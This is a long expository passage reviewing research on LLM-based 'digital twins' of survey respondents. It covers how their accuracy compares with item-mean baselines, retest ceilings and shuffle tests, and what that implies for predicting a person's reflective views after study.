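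The vaccine and African countries examples suggest a problem for predicting reflective views. The twins were supposed to answer as people do today, but they often answered like someone who had looked up the facts or worked out the odds. If the same thing happens with insects, the twin's account of the woman's present opinion may already include facts that she would only learn during her month of reading. Comparing the twin's "before" and "after" answers would then understate how much the reading changes her opinion, and might miss the change altogether.

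Political slant seems to depend on the model and the questions. Park and colleagues used a later model and found almost no lean in either direction on 92 survey questions related to ideology.

### What the slope of the error reveals

*Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (Zhang and Ma, 2026) repeated the Twin-2K-500 test with six other models. Average accuracy was again between 67.8% and 72.0%. The models differed much more in how many of the 16 experimental results they reproduced, from 5 to 11.

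The paper also tests whether people who give higher answers have twins that give higher answers. The correlation was below 0.30 for most tasks, and for about half of the tasks it was no higher than chance could produce. A twin can score high on accuracy by staying near the typical answer, regardless of which person it represents.

For each task, Zhang and Ma then measured how the error, meaning the twin's answer minus the person's, changed as the person's answer rose. The slope was negative in every task. Twins tended to answer too high for people with low answers and too low for people with high answers.

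A slope of 0 would mean that the twins' answers differ from one another, on average, by as much as the people's do. A slope of −1 would mean that the twins' answers have no linear relation to the people's, and a person-blind baseline has a slope of exactly −1. If the slope is −0.9 and two people answer 40 and 80 on a scale from 0 to 100, their twins' answers would on average be only 4 points apart. If the correlation is 0.3 and the twins' answers are as varied as the people's, the slope is about −0.7. The twins' answers were less varied than the people's, which moves the slope closer to −1.

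A twin can have a negative slope without being at fault. Even a twin that gave the record exactly the right weight would have a slope of ρ² − 1, where ρ is the correlation between the answers inferred from the record and people's actual answers. That is −0.51 for a ρ of 0.7 and −0.99 for a ρ of 0.1. People's own retest answers would usually show a negative slope too. The slope therefore measures how strongly predictions bunch together, but it doesn't distinguish between a record that contains too little information and a model that uses a good record poorly.

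Zhang and Ma predicted personality from different parts of the record. The slope was closest to zero with the full record. A selection of the measures most closely related to personality did nearly as well, while demographics alone did much worse. For the woman, this suggests that a few good questions about animals would help more than another hour of questions about her working life.

Even with the full record, the twins' answers to the personality questions were related to one another differently from people's. More than half of the questions had a significantly different weight within their trait for twins than for people. A twin can therefore get roughly the right score for openness from the wrong combination of answers, and predictions made this way may fail on less familiar questions.

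### Questions near the record and far from it

These tests show that a model can predict many of a person's existing views when the record bears on them. The record helps less as the questions move further from what it covers, even within one study. Across all 150 survey questions, Park and colleagues' interview twins were 9 points more accurate than the demographic twins. The advantage was 5 points on questions whose answers the transcript neither stated nor clearly implied, and there was no advantage in the economic games. Park and colleagues warn that an interview about fashion would not be worth collecting to predict answers about exercise.

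The model's prior is also unusually well suited to the General Social Survey. The survey has run since 1972 and researchers have often published its results, so a language model's training data probably includes a good deal about how Americans answer it. There is no comparable literature on what ordinary people think of insects after a month of study.

Telling a twin that circumstances have changed may not change its answers. Zhang and Ma used another dataset, in which Americans answered surveys repeatedly during the COVID-19 pandemic. Adding the survey date and a description of events at the time barely affected accuracy, which stayed between 76.5% and 77.0% for one model, although the models usually recognized the date and the events when asked. This may be because the records already included people's answers about the pandemic from the same wave. Still, the result gives no reason to expect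 that a line such as "she has now studied insects for a month" will have the right effect.

A team could hide the woman's present opinion about insects and see whether a twin predicts it. That would be a fair test of predicting what she says without studying the question, and asking her again in two weeks would show how settled her opinion is. Neither step would test the twin's prediction of her reflective view, which she has not formed. If the team paid her to study for the month and then asked her, it could compare the twin's prediction with her answer. It could not properly retest her, though, because she would begin a second month already knowing what she learned in the first.

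## Tests with new studies on the same people

A harder test is to invite people back for studies that have little in common with their records. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) did this with the Twin-2K-500 panel in *A Mega-Study of Digital Twins Reveals Strengths, Weaknesses and Opportunities*. (*Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, mentioned earlier, is a later version of the same paper.) Between April and June 2025, 1,784 panel members took part in one or more of 19 new studies. Their digital twins then took the same studies.

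Team members designed the studies around their own research, so the topics vary a lot. Participants judged hidden fees, chose between luxury sweaters, predicted the mood of a book's next chapter, and described what they wanted from an employer. Some studies repeated published experiments, and others used new material. The team preregistered 164 outcomes, such as how willing someone would be to share an article.

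For each participant, GPT-4.1 received the person's 500 earlier answers (about 128,000 characters), then the same randomly assigned version of the survey that the person had taken. Its instructions were to allow for "human cognitive limitations, uncertainty, and biases".

### Better at ranking people than at matching them

The study uses two main scores, accuracy and correlation. Accuracy is 1 minus the average distance between the twin's answer and the person's, as a share of the answer scale. Near misses therefore earn partial credit, as they did in the Twin-2K-500 tests. The correlation shows whether people who give higher answers have twins that also give higher answers, and the team calculated it separately for each outcome.

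| What the model knew about the person | Accuracy | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Full record | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Nothing | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| Random answers, no model | 0.629 | 0.001 |

Twins given the full record were 0.2 percentage points more accurate than twins given 14 demographic facts, a difference that chance could easily produce. They were 1.4 points more accurate than twins given no information. For comparison, the panel's retest agreement was 0.817, though on different questions.

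The record improved the correlation more. The correlation was positive for 157 of the 164 outcomes, but it was still low. If answers follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.197 means the twins rank two randomly chosen people correctly about 56% of the time. Some of this small advantage over chance may not come from the record. Even without any information about the person, the model's correlation was 0.080, because participants in the same study often saw different versions of a question and the model's answers changed with the version.

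Correlation can rise while accuracy stays the same. In the earlier example, two people rate their lack of control over life at 2 and 4 out of 7. Twins built from demographics might both answer 3, while the full-record twins answer 3 and 5. All four answers are one point off, but only the full-record twins put the two people in the right order. The result was similar for the study's real question about lack of control, where the full record raised the correlation from 0.105 to 0.555 but accuracy only from 0.892 to 0.907.

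A firm could use twins that rank people correctly to find out which customers are more likely to buy something, but those twins would be of very little use for predicting whether the woman would give insects a 3 or a 5.

The twins' average answers were also off, by the 0.35 standard deviations mentioned earlier. Peng and colleagues compare this to the error from estimating the population average by asking about ten real people. With a gap this large, a person-blind baseline should do better than the twins, because a twin's correlation must exceed the gap to beat the baseline, and here the correlation is only about 0.2. *Item-Mean Surrogates* tested this on the mega-study's data and found that the average human answer was slightly more accurate than the twins.

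### Is the record at fault, or the model?

A low correlation could mean that the record contains little information about the new questions, or that the model uses the information badly. To find out which, Peng and colleagues gave the same records to decision trees, which also learned from other participants' answers to each target question. Even with 650 other participants, the trees' average correlation stayed below 0.29. Much of the problem is therefore in the record, since several hundred answers to well-established psychological scales apparently reveal little about how someone will answer a new question, or at least little that a standard statistical method can find.

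The model did fairly well by this standard. Its correlation matched that of trees trained on about 180 people, although it was given nobody's answers to the new questions. Its accuracy only matched that of trees trained on about 75. Nobody has yet finished the month of study, so the woman's case needs a method that works without other people's answers, and the twins' result is encouraging in that respect.

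Changing the model didn't help much. The team tried GPT-5, DeepSeek, Centaur (a model fine-tuned on human behaviour) and several versions of Gemini, including Gemini 3 Pro. The original GPT-4.1 with its randomness setting at zero gave the best results, with an accuracy of 0.752 and a correlation of 0.232. Newer models may do better, but they can't add information that is missing from the record.

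### Five distortions

Peng and colleagues group the twins' errors into five distortions. To measure two of them, they compared the answers of twins built from the full record with three other sets of answers, again measuring distance as a share of the scale. On average, a twin was 0.252 from its own person, 0.175 from the empty-persona run, and 0.132 from a twin built from demographics alone. Even with 500 of a person's answers in the prompt, a twin answered more like the bare model than like the person. The paper calls this insufficient individuation, and it calls the even closer match to the demographic twins stereotyping.

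The distance to the empty-persona run needs careful interpretation. Under the earlier formula, even an unbiased twin that used the record perfectly would be closer to the average answer than to the person's own unless ρ was above about 0.7, and the records in this study support only a much lower ρ.

The twins' answers also differ from one another more than the twins' information justifies. They varied less than people's answers for 154 of the 164 outcomes, and *Item-Mean Surrogates* puts their typical standard deviation at 63% of the human one. But if a record predicts answers with a correlation of about 0.2, the best guesses based on it should vary only about 20% as much as people's answers do. These averages imply that when two twins are 10 points apart, the people they represent are only about 3 points apart. The extra variation might suit a simulation of a whole population, but it is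 mostly error in a prediction about one person.

Stereotyping would explain some of that error. In the study on hidden fees, conservatives supported price regulation less than liberals did, among both people and twins, but the twins of liberals supported it more than actual liberals did. This matches the exaggerated link with ideology that Park and colleagues found in survey answers.

Accuracy also differed between groups, which the paper calls representation bias. Twins were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes, moderate politics and moderate religious attendance. The training data may contain more writing by people with more education and money. Twins may have been more accurate for moderates simply because moderates probably give more answers near the middle of the scale, where a cautious guess can't be very wrong.

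The other two distortions, ideological bias and hyper-rationality, matter most for predicting reflective views because they show how the model fills the gaps. The twins' answers more often described people as fair and trustworthy than their humans' answers did. They also showed more willingness to pay taxes to improve healthcare for everyone, and gave more weight to an employer's sustainability and less to its prestige. In another study, people disapproved of donors who gave money to both political parties, especially when the donors seemed self-interested. The twins' ratings were less critical and sometimes favorable.

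The twins' answers also showed more comfort with technology than people's did, with weaker objections to hiring algorithms and targeted advertising. The twins rated ideas as less creative when told they came from a human, whereas people rated ideas lower when told they came from an AI.

The twins who were so willing to fund healthcare were also more likely than people to think that everyone should take care of themselves, so their lean isn't simply left-wing or right-wing. They may instead tend towards the answer that sounds good, and the correlations were lower on questions where social desirability was an obvious factor. Concern for insects sounds kind, so this tendency could make the woman's twin more concerned about harm to them than she would be.

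The model also filled in facts about people's lives. When the survey asked about their fathers' education, almost every twin answered that their father had only finished high school. None of the 14 demographic facts in the record covers this, and the model seems to have chosen one plausible answer and given it to nearly everyone. In the sweater study, about 54% of people reported owning luxury goods, compared with 26% of their twins.

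Hyper-rationality means that twins' answers show more knowledge and better reasoning than those of the people they simulate. The twins were much more accurate than people on factual questions about fees. They chose the textbook answer more often in questions about using numbers to make decisions, and they showed more knowledge of how recommendation algorithms work. They were also more likely to report considering what the algorithm would recommend next when choosing what to watch or read. These differences appeared even though the prompt told the model to allow for human limitations.

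The paper suggests thinking of twins as "hyper-rational, quasi-omniscient versions of humans", and says they might be more useful as well-informed advisers than as copies. That sounds rather like the informed self in idealized adviser theories. The twin already knows what the person would learn, which might help in predicting a reflective view, but the paper adds that the twin's values come partly from the model. An informed version of the woman would weigh new knowledge in her own way, and these studies don't test whether a twin can do that. Her twin may just have the model's knowledge and some of its values, combined with her demographics.

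### Famous experiments and less familiar ones

One of the 19 studies used two scenarios to test the default effect, the tendency to stay with whatever option one already has. The first, about organ donation, used the wording of a 2003 experiment by Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein. Some participants read that they were already registered as donors and could opt out, while others read that they were not registered and could opt in. The second scenario varied the default in the same way for a green electricity supplier.

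The twins showed a strong default effect for organ donation, as in the famous result, and no clear effect for green energy. The 600 people they represented showed the opposite pattern. Among the people who began as registered donors, 61% stayed registered, which is hardly more than the share of all participants who chose to be donors (59%). Among the twins who began as registered donors, 88% stayed registered.

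The likely cause is contamination, meaning that the experiment was in the model's training data. Many articles and textbooks describe the 2003 study, so a model that recognizes the scenario can predict the published finding without using anything about the participant. The contrast is imperfect, though, because the green energy scenario also came from a published study, from 2008, and the team changed only the names of the companies. Either that small change was enough to stop the model from recognizing the scenario, or its training data contained much less about the green energy study.

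Other results in the mega-study fit the same pattern:

| Experiment | Material | People | Twins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organ donation default | Famous, original wording | No clear effect | Strong effect |
| Reminder to think about accuracy before sharing news | Well-known finding | No reliable effect | Shared false news less readily, as in earlier research |
| Green energy default | Less famous, new company names | Strong effect | No clear effect |
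| Adding a worse third product to make a similar one look better | Well-known effect, new products | Effect present | No clear effect |
| Digital certificate of ownership for a sweater | Recent, little known | Higher price estimates | No change in price estimates |

In each of these five cases, the twins gave the wrong overall result. When the experiment was well known, they showed an effect that people didn't, and when the material was new or obscure, they missed an effect that people showed. The twins did better in some other comparisons. For example, they judged it less fair to target customers by demographic group than to target everyone, as people did, and their average ratings were similar to people's.

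Twins can also get the overall effect wrong and still predict some individuals' choices. They made the same choice as their humans 69% of the time in the green energy scenario, where they did not show the published effect, and 58% of the time in the organ donation scenario, where they did.

Specialists seem to find these errors hard to anticipate. Peng and colleagues asked 68 people, mainly academics and managers, to predict results for humans and twins in five of the studies. The real average effect for humans was within the range of their predictions in all five studies, but the effect for twins was outside the range predicted for them in three. A user correcting a twin's answer by intuition would probably do no better.

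The literature on the insect question includes well-known experiments on bees and arguments about large numbers of small animals. A twin could predict the reaction people usually describe when they write about this material. The woman's own reaction might differ, as it did for the 600 people who read about organ donation.

### Considering the other side

Developers train language models to be obedient, so "Obedient Twins" tested whether twins would follow survey instructions too readily. In the task closest to reflection, participants with an opinion had to consider the other side, and the twins changed their answers less than people did. The twins also reacted less than people when instructed to imagine themselves in various situations.

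This error differs from the one in Park and colleagues' five experiments, where twins reacted far too strongly. One possible reason is that those experiments had all been published, so the model may have learned the expected results. But twins also overreacted in one case in the mega-study. Writing about gratitude, or about a time when they lacked control, changed the twins' reported feelings more than it changed people's. The expected effect there was obvious from the task itself.

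If that is the explanation, twins overreact when the expected response is obvious and barely react when it depends on the person. Most of what the woman reads in her month would have effects that depend on the person. No rule determines how much an argument about insect pain should change someone's mind, so her twin might stay too close to its starting view. The mega-study has too few tasks like this to settle the matter, and considering the other side for a few minutes is very different from reading for a month.

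### Training on some studies and predicting others

Fine-tuning is another way to study distance. SocSci210 is a collection of 210 social-science experiments with more than 400,000 participants. Its creators fine-tuned a language model on 170 experiments and kept the other 40 for testing. *Item-Mean Surrogates* scores the predictions with de-meaned R², which is roughly the share of the variation in people's deviations from the mean that the predictions account for.

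| Model | Studies used in training | New studies |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned to reproduce people's answers | 7.57% | 0.73% |
| Fine-tuned to prefer some answers over others | 3.65% | 1.83% |
| GPT-4o-mini, not fine-tuned | 1.50% | 1.77% |

The model fine-tuned to reproduce answers lost about nine tenths of its score on new studies. The untuned model did about as well on the new studies as on the others, so the new ones weren't simply harder. Part of the 7.57% on the studies used in training may come from memory, since the fine-tuned model had already seen answers from them. The correlation between its predictions of average answers and people's actual averages also fell, from 0.905 on the studies used in training to 0.496 on the new ones.

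On new studies, this model did worse than GPT-4o-mini, which had no such training. The comparison isn't perfect, because the creators fine-tuned a different model. But something similar happened in the mega-study when Peng's team fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on the panel's earlier answers and tested it on the new outcomes. On a scale from 0 to 100, the typical gap between the model's average answer and people's grew from 8.6 points to 20.3.

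Park and colleagues' fine-tuned model did well on the General Social Survey after learning from other people's answers to the same questions. For the insect question, a fine-tuned model would have to apply what it learned from other studies, which the SocSci210 models did badly.

### Why there is no curve

Together, these studies suggest that predictions about individuals get worse as counterfactual distance grows, but they don't show how fast. In Park and colleagues' study, twins with interviews and survey answers were 12 points more accurate than demographic twins on familiar survey questions. In the mega-study, the full record made a difference of 0.2 points. These two results aren't directly comparable because they come from different models, records and scoring methods. Park and colleagues counted exact matches, while the mega-study gave credit for near misses. SocSci210 measures the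 distance between a new study and the studies a model trained on, not the distance between a question and one person's record.

Some comparisons within a single dataset are cleaner. *Item-Mean Surrogates* divided the Twin-2K-500 questions into groups. The model recovered person-by-item signal worth 13.4% of the variation in people's deviations on ten questions about the participant's own support for particular policies, and 0.4% on 29 questions outside the policy task. The available signal was about equally large in both groups, at 55.7% and 49.7%. The record includes party and ideology, so it is much closer to the policy questions than to the rest. This is probably the clearest sign that distance from the record matters, though the comparison has only two data points and the two groups of questions differ in other ways.

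The mega-study had similar extremes. The panel's records already included a scale of consumer minimalism, which measures how much someone likes owning few things. When a new study asked about bare and cluttered rooms, both people and twins with high scores preferred the bare ones. But twins' ratings of how creative various ideas were did not correlate significantly with their humans' ratings, and the records contained little that would help predict them.

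Jia, Sharma and colleagues (2026) come closest to varying distance on purpose in *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?* They used a Dutch panel whose members answer surveys year after year, built twins from answers given before 2023, and tested them on later answers from the same people. In one task, the twins used answers to the panel's regular questionnaires on subjects such as health, work and politics to predict answers to one-off surveys on particular topics. In the other, they used answers to the one-off surveys to predict answers to the regular questionnaires. Each task used 500 people.

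On the regular questionnaires, GPT-5.4 gave the exact answer 47.8% of the time with no information about the person. Background facts raised this to 50.7%, and a written summary of the person's earlier answers raised it to 52.1%. Jia and colleagues then added the earlier answers whose questions were closest in meaning to the target question, which raised it by only one more point, to 53.1%. The summary may have already covered most of what was useful, or even the closest questions may not have been closely related to the target.

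The twins came closest to the overall pattern of people's answers on family, politics, values and religion, and did worse on leisure, social life and personality. This may be because some topics are further from the record, or because some questions are easier to predict. The twins were most accurate on questions that most people answer similarly, and a model can do well on those without knowing anything about the person. High accuracy on a question therefore doesn't show that the question is close to the record.

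The missing curve may not be hard to draw. The retrieval step in the Dutch study already calculates how similar each earlier question is to the target. A researcher could plot the twins' correlation with people against that similarity, comparing only questions on which people disagree to about the same extent. The same analysis is possible with the mega-study's data, which are public. Similarity in meaning is only a rough measure of counterfactual distance, since someone's answer about spiders may predict their view of insects less well than their answer about vegetarianism does. It would still be better than sorting studies into near and far by eye.

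Generating twins' answers is cheap. Venkat, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *ExploraTwin, a Non-Profit Research Platform for Digital Twin Simulations*, gave each of the same 19 studies to 300 twins for about one cent per twin. The twins gave a usable answer to 99.6% of the questions on the first attempt, but the team checked only the form of the answers, not whether they matched people's. Human answers are the expensive part, and all the existing ones record views that people held without a month of study, so a curve drawn from them would stop at the second step of the ladder.

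## Repeated answers and how much of a prediction comes from the person

A twin can score well by staying near the typical answer. To measure how much of a prediction comes from the person, researchers have to subtract from each answer the part common to everyone and score the twin on the rest. Daehwan Ahn, Chengfeng Mao and Dokyun Lee do this with four public datasets in *Item-Mean Surrogates*. In one dataset, people answered the same questions twice, so they could also estimate how much of the rest is predictable.

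### Splitting an answer into parts

Suppose three people rate three statements from 0 (disagree) to 100 (agree), then rate them again a month later. The statements are that harm to insects matters in its own right, that higher taxes should pay for healthcare, and that trying new food is fun.

| | Insects | Healthcare | New food |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 65, then 55 | 50, then 50 | 75, then 85 |
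| Ben | 15, then 25 | 75, then 65 | 70, then 70 |
| Cleo | 40, then 40 | 55, then 65 | 35, then 25 |
| Average, both times | 40 | 60 | 60 |

Ahn, Mao and Lee split answers like these in three steps:

1. They subtract the item mean, which is the average human answer to the question. Ana's first rating for insects is 65 and the item mean is 40, so her deviation is +25.
2. They divide the deviation into stable signal, which both occasions share, and noise, which changes between them. Ana's two ratings average 60, which is 20 above the item mean. Her stable signal is therefore +20, and the other 5 points of her first rating are noise.
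3. They divide the stable signal into a person signal and a person-by-item signal. Ana's stable signals on the three questions are +20, −10 and +20, which average +10. This average is her person signal, a general tendency to give higher answers than other people. Whatever is left on each question is her person-by-item signal: +10 for insects, −20 for healthcare and +10 for new food.

An average of only two answers, like Ana's 60, still contains some noise. The real analysis therefore fits a statistical model to everyone's answers and estimates how much of the total variation comes from each part, rather than calculating these values for each person.

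The next table splits all nine first answers in this way and adds the predictions of an invented model. The model predicts 45, 75 and 55 for Ana, 40, 70 and 50 for Ben, and 35, 65 and 45 for Cleo.

| | Deviation | Stable signal | Noise | Person signal | Person-by-item signal | Model's deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana, insects | +25 | +20 | +5 | +10 | +10 | +5 |
| Ana, healthcare | −10 | −10 | 0 | +10 | −20 | +15 |
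| Ana, new food | +15 | +20 | −5 | +10 | +10 | −5 |
| Ben, insects | −25 | −20 | −5 | 0 | −20 | 0 |
| Ben, healthcare | +15 | +10 | +5 | 0 | +10 | +10 |
| Ben, new food | +10 | +10 | 0 | 0 | +10 | −10 |
| Cleo, insects | 0 | 0 | 0 | −10 | +10 | −5 |
| Cleo, healthcare | −5 | 0 | −5 | −10 | +10 | +5 |
| Cleo, new food | −25 | −30 | +5 | −10 | −20 | −15 |

The model's predictions reflect a little of Ana's and Cleo's general tendencies, but nothing specific to any question. The average prediction is also 10 points too high for healthcare and 10 points too low for new food.

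De-meaned R² is the squared correlation between the people's deviations and the model's, with both measured from the human item mean:

De-meaned R² = [correlation of (answer − item mean) with (prediction − item mean)]²

Multiplying the person's deviation by the model's in each row and adding up the nine results gives 300. The people's squared deviations add up to 2,550 and the model's to 750. Both columns of deviations sum to zero, so the squared correlation is 300² ÷ (2,550 × 750), or about 4.7%. If the model had the right averages, its squared deviations would add up to only 150 and the squared correlation would be 23.5%.

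This model's predictions are less accurate than simply predicting the item mean for everyone, which uses no information about any individual. On a 100-point scale, the model is off by 15.6 points on average, and the item mean is off by 14.4. Without that comparison, the model's accuracy would look respectable.

De-meaned R² also misses some errors. Because correlation ignores overall scale, a twin whose deviations were all exactly half the size of the person's would get a perfect score.

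### Four datasets

Ahn, Mao and Lee scored the twins from the mega-study, Twin-2K-500 and SocSci210, and GPT-3's predictions for participants in the American National Election Studies (ANES), a long-running political survey. They calculated each item mean from other participants' answers only, so that nobody's answer helped to predict itself.

| Dataset and model | Model's accuracy | Accuracy of the item mean | De-meaned R² |
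|---|---|---|---|
| Mega-study, GPT-4.1 | 75.8 | 76.9 | 4.4% |
| Twin-2K-500, GPT-4.1-mini | 72.7 | 75.6 | 5.3% |
| ANES, GPT-3 | 75.3 | 76.6 | 10.8% |
| SocSci210 (new studies), fine-tuned model | 71.4 | 73.3 | 1.8% |

The accuracy rules differ between rows, so accuracy can only be compared within a row. The item mean is the most accurate in every row. The paper calls this pattern item-mean surrogacy, meaning that the models predict fairly well which questions get high answers but explain little of how one person differs from another.

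On the ANES questions about ideology and party, GPT-3's predictions account for 21% and 19% of the variation between people, but they account for only 5% on political interest and 0.05% on patriotism.

A user can't simply replace the twin with the item mean, because the item mean is available only after other people have answered the question. Jia and colleagues left such baselines out of their Dutch study for that reason. The comparison is still useful, because if a prediction that ignores the person scores higher than the twin, the twin's accuracy can't show that it has captured the person. Jia and colleagues also reviewed 52 empirical papers that support using language models in place of human respondents. Six of them scored predictions against each participant's answers across several questions, and none of those six reported an item-mean baseline.

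### How much of the rest is predictable

Noise in people's answers explains only part of the twins' low de-meaned R². Ahn, Mao and Lee estimated the noise from 49 questions in Twin-2K-500 that people had answered twice, typically about four weeks apart. Stable signal makes up 61.2% of the variation in deviations, and noise makes up the other 38.8%. No predictor can explain the noise, so the highest possible de-meaned R² on these questions is 61.2%. The twins' 5.3% is about 9% of that.

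A person's earlier answer wouldn't reach the ceiling either, because it is also noisy. The correlation between the deviations on the two occasions is 0.612, so using the first answer to predict the second would give a de-meaned R² of about 37%, which is still seven times the twins' score.

The split of the stable signal shows where the twins fall short:

| Part of the deviation | Share of the variation | Recovered by the person's earlier answer | Recovered by the twin |
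|---|---|---|---|
| Person signal | 6.4% | 88% | 32% |
| Person-by-item signal | 54.8% | 58% | 10% |
| Noise | 38.8% | – | – |

"Recovered" means the share of that signal that a straight-line prediction from the earlier answer or the twin's answer would account for. The twin recovers about a third of the person signal, which is itself a small part of what makes people different. That signal might not even reflect opinion, because the 49 questions cover many subjects and someone who gives high answers to most of them may just prefer the upper end of the scale.

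Nearly all the stable difference between people is specific to the question, and the twin recovers a tenth of this person-by-item signal. The 58% recovered from one earlier answer shows that a predictor with the right information could recover much more. By the same arithmetic, the average of two earlier answers would recover roughly three quarters.

The twins do better when the record covers the subject. They recovered 13.4% of the variation on the ten policy questions, which is about a quarter of the person-by-item signal available there. On questions outside the policy task, they recovered 0.4%, less than a hundredth of the available signal.

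The same participants also estimated what percentage of the public supports each of the ten policies. For these estimates, the twins recovered 1.5%, while people's own earlier estimates recovered 15.8%. A record can therefore be close to a question in topic but help little in predicting the answer. Knowing that a woman is a committed liberal helps predict whether she supports a carbon tax, but is less useful for predicting how popular she thinks it is. The two sets of questions used different answer scales, so the comparison is rough.

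To see how well answers could be predicted from the records, the team also gave them to ridge regression, an ordinary statistical method. Like the mega-study's decision trees, it learned from other participants' answers. It reached a de-meaned R² of 15.4% in Twin-2K-500, which is about three times the twins' score but only a quarter of the ceiling, and 9.0% in the mega-study, about twice the twins' score.

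The ceiling for predicting a reflective view is unknown. It might be far below 61%, because the woman's conclusion may depend on what she happens to read first, which no one could predict from her record alone. It might also be higher, because people answer many survey questions off the cuff, and a month of study might leave them with steadier opinions than they have about a hypothetical vaccine.

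### Why the average loses in one study

Park and colleagues found the opposite on the General Social Survey, where their combined twins beat the sample's most common answer by 13 points. Three differences between the studies could explain why a baseline that ignores individual differences outperformed predictions in the four datasets but not on this survey.

Scoring only exact matches and giving credit for near misses can rank the same predictions differently. Suppose a third of people answer 2 on a five-point scale, a third answer 3 and a third answer 4. A baseline that predicts 3 for everybody is exactly right 33% of the time, but scores 83% with credit for near misses. A twin that is exactly right half the time and two steps off otherwise scores 50% on exact matches and 75% with credit for near misses. The twin beats the baseline on exact matches, which is how Park's team scored the survey,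 but loses to it when near misses count.

The choice of score also explains why two teams reached opposite conclusions about twins built from the same records. Toubia and colleagues compared the twins' accuracy with retest accuracy, while Peng and colleagues used correlations within each question, which predicting the item mean for everyone can't improve. When Ahn, Mao and Lee reconstructed Toubia and colleagues' test, the twins reached 89.0% of retest accuracy, but the item mean reached 92.6%.

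The score can't be the whole explanation, though. On personality traits, Park and colleagues measured the size of the error, and their combined twins still did clearly better than the sample average. On survey questions with ordered options, these twins' answers had a correlation of 0.64 with people's answers, compared with 0.76 when people answered again. Both correlations are estimated for the leanings behind the answers, which makes them higher than ordinary correlations, but they are still far above the mega-study's 0.2.

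Another difference is how closely the record relates to the question. Park's team predicted survey answers from other answers to the same survey and a long interview on similar subjects. In the economic games, the same twins predicted people's choices no better than the sample average did. Since neither the model nor the people had changed, the weaker result seems to be because the games were less closely related to the record, though the twins' tendency to make the most profitable choices may have contributed.

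Another difference is that Park's main results come from Claude Opus 5.5, while the results on the four datasets come from older models. The newer model presumably helps, but GPT-4o, an older model, also beat the most common answer when given the interviews, so the advantage doesn't depend on having the newest model.

Anyone with the data could find out how much the choice of score matters by calculating de-meaned R² for the survey questions with ordered answers. The effects of the model and of the record's closeness are harder to separate, because Opus 5.5 predicted answers that were mostly close to the record, the older models predicted answers that were mostly far from it, and neither team ran Opus 5.5 on the mega-study's questions. Closeness probably matters more, given the results from the games and the policy questions, but the existing comparisons don't show how much of the 13 points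 comes from each.

They also don't show whether a twin fails on distant questions because the record lacks the information or because the model doesn't use it. The ridge regression suggests that both are partly responsible.

### Running the model without the record

De-meaned R² requires real answers, but some simpler checks don't. The easiest is the empty-persona run, in which the model gets no information about the person. In the mega-study, GPT-4.1's de-meaned R² was 0.10% in this condition, 2.19% with demographic facts and 4.44% with the full record. The demographic facts recovered 3.1 points of person-by-item signal, and the several hundred other answers added only 1.2.

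Even without human answers to compare against, a run can show whether the description of a person affects the output. *Probe What-If Worlds Before You Ship* (2026) reports a simulation in which invented professionals decided which clinical-trial cases to review first. On a scale from 0 to 1, the link between profession and priority was 0.928 with the persona descriptions and 0.063 without them. The descriptions clearly drove the result, but it may still be inaccurate. A link of 0.928 means that profession almost determines the decision, and real members of the same profession may well disagree with each other more than that.

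Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test with real people in *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*. They gave four models Facebook posts by 125 users, typically about 870 words each, and asked the models to fill in a 60-question personality questionnaire as the user who wrote them. They then compared the resulting trait scores, which run from 1 to 5, with the users' real scores. As baselines, they ran the models with no posts and drew random scores from the distribution in an older sample of more than 130,000 people.

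The posts reduced GPT-4's average error on openness from 0.58 to 0.50, but they didn't help Gemma, a small open model, whose error was 0.49 with the posts and 0.47 without them. Llama 3.1, another small model, also had an error of 0.47 without the posts. Random draws had an error of 0.68, but they are a weak baseline. If scores follow a bell curve, a random draw has an average error about 40% larger than a constant guess at the average.

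More text didn't reliably help either. As the team gave GPT-4 more of each of the six longest sets of posts, its error fell for some traits and people and rose for others. Bhattacharyya, Singla and colleagues (2026) studied invented personas in *How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?* and found that adding attributes made the models' internal representations of the personas more alike.

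The largest improvement in the Facebook study is somewhat suspect. When Llama answered the whole questionnaire at once, its error for agreeableness was 1.33 without the person's posts and 0.68 with them. Guessing the middle of the scale would probably give an error smaller than 1.33. The posts may therefore have helped mainly by making Llama answer like an ordinary person, which a stranger's posts might also have done.

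If the woman's twin and the empty-persona run give different answers about insects, her record has had some effect. But any long record might have moved the model in that direction, so a single comparison can't show that the difference came from the contents of her record.

### Giving the prediction to someone else

Ahn, Mao and Lee addressed this problem with a reassignment test. They shuffled the predictions for the mega-study participants, so that each person got the prediction for somebody else in the same study. Over 10,000 shuffles, de-meaned R² averaged 0.002%, compared with 4.44% for the original pairing, and never exceeded 0.036%. The twins' small success therefore depends on matching each prediction with the right person.

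The test doesn't show that the twin's success depends on anything beyond demographics. Shuffling usually pairs a young liberal with the prediction for someone of a different age or politics, so a twin built only from those facts would also lose its score. A stricter version would shuffle only among people with the same age, gender, race and politics. Any score lost in those shuffles would have come from the rest of the record.

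Nobody has real answers to the insect question, so a researcher can't score the shuffled predictions against them. The researcher could instead give the model other people's records and ask it to predict their views after a month of study. If a hundred strangers' records lead to much the same conclusion as the woman's, we learn almost nothing about her in particular from the prediction. If the conclusions vary, the records do affect the prediction, though the model may still be using them wrongly.

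The researcher could also ask all these people what they think of insects today and run the full test on those answers. If a twin fails, the researcher has no good reason to trust its prediction of what the woman would think after a month. Passing would be some evidence that the twin can predict her present view, but not that it can predict her later one.

### Changing the model

A prediction that comes from the person's record should stay much the same when the model changes. In the mega-study, four other models (GPT-5, DeepSeek and two versions of Gemini) had a de-meaned R² between 2.2% and 3.4%. GPT-4.1 scored 3.1% at its default randomness setting and 4.4% with the setting at zero, so changing the setting mattered about as much as changing the model. The models were similarly weak, but these scores don't measure whether their predictions for the same person agree.

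One way to measure the model's influence is to run the same persona on different models. Roytburg and Ippolito (2026) did this in *Disentangling Models from Personas in Heterogeneous LLM Simulations*, using simulated social networks of 20 to 40 AI agents that wrote posts and commented on them. Each agent ran on one of five models and had a persona, which consisted of a name, a short biography and up to five sample posts. The researchers rotated the assignments so that the same persona ran on different models in different simulations, then calculated how much of the variation in comments per post came from the model and how much from the persona.

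| Models in the network | Explained by the model | Explained by the persona |
|---|---|---|
| Two | 10.2% | 8.6% |
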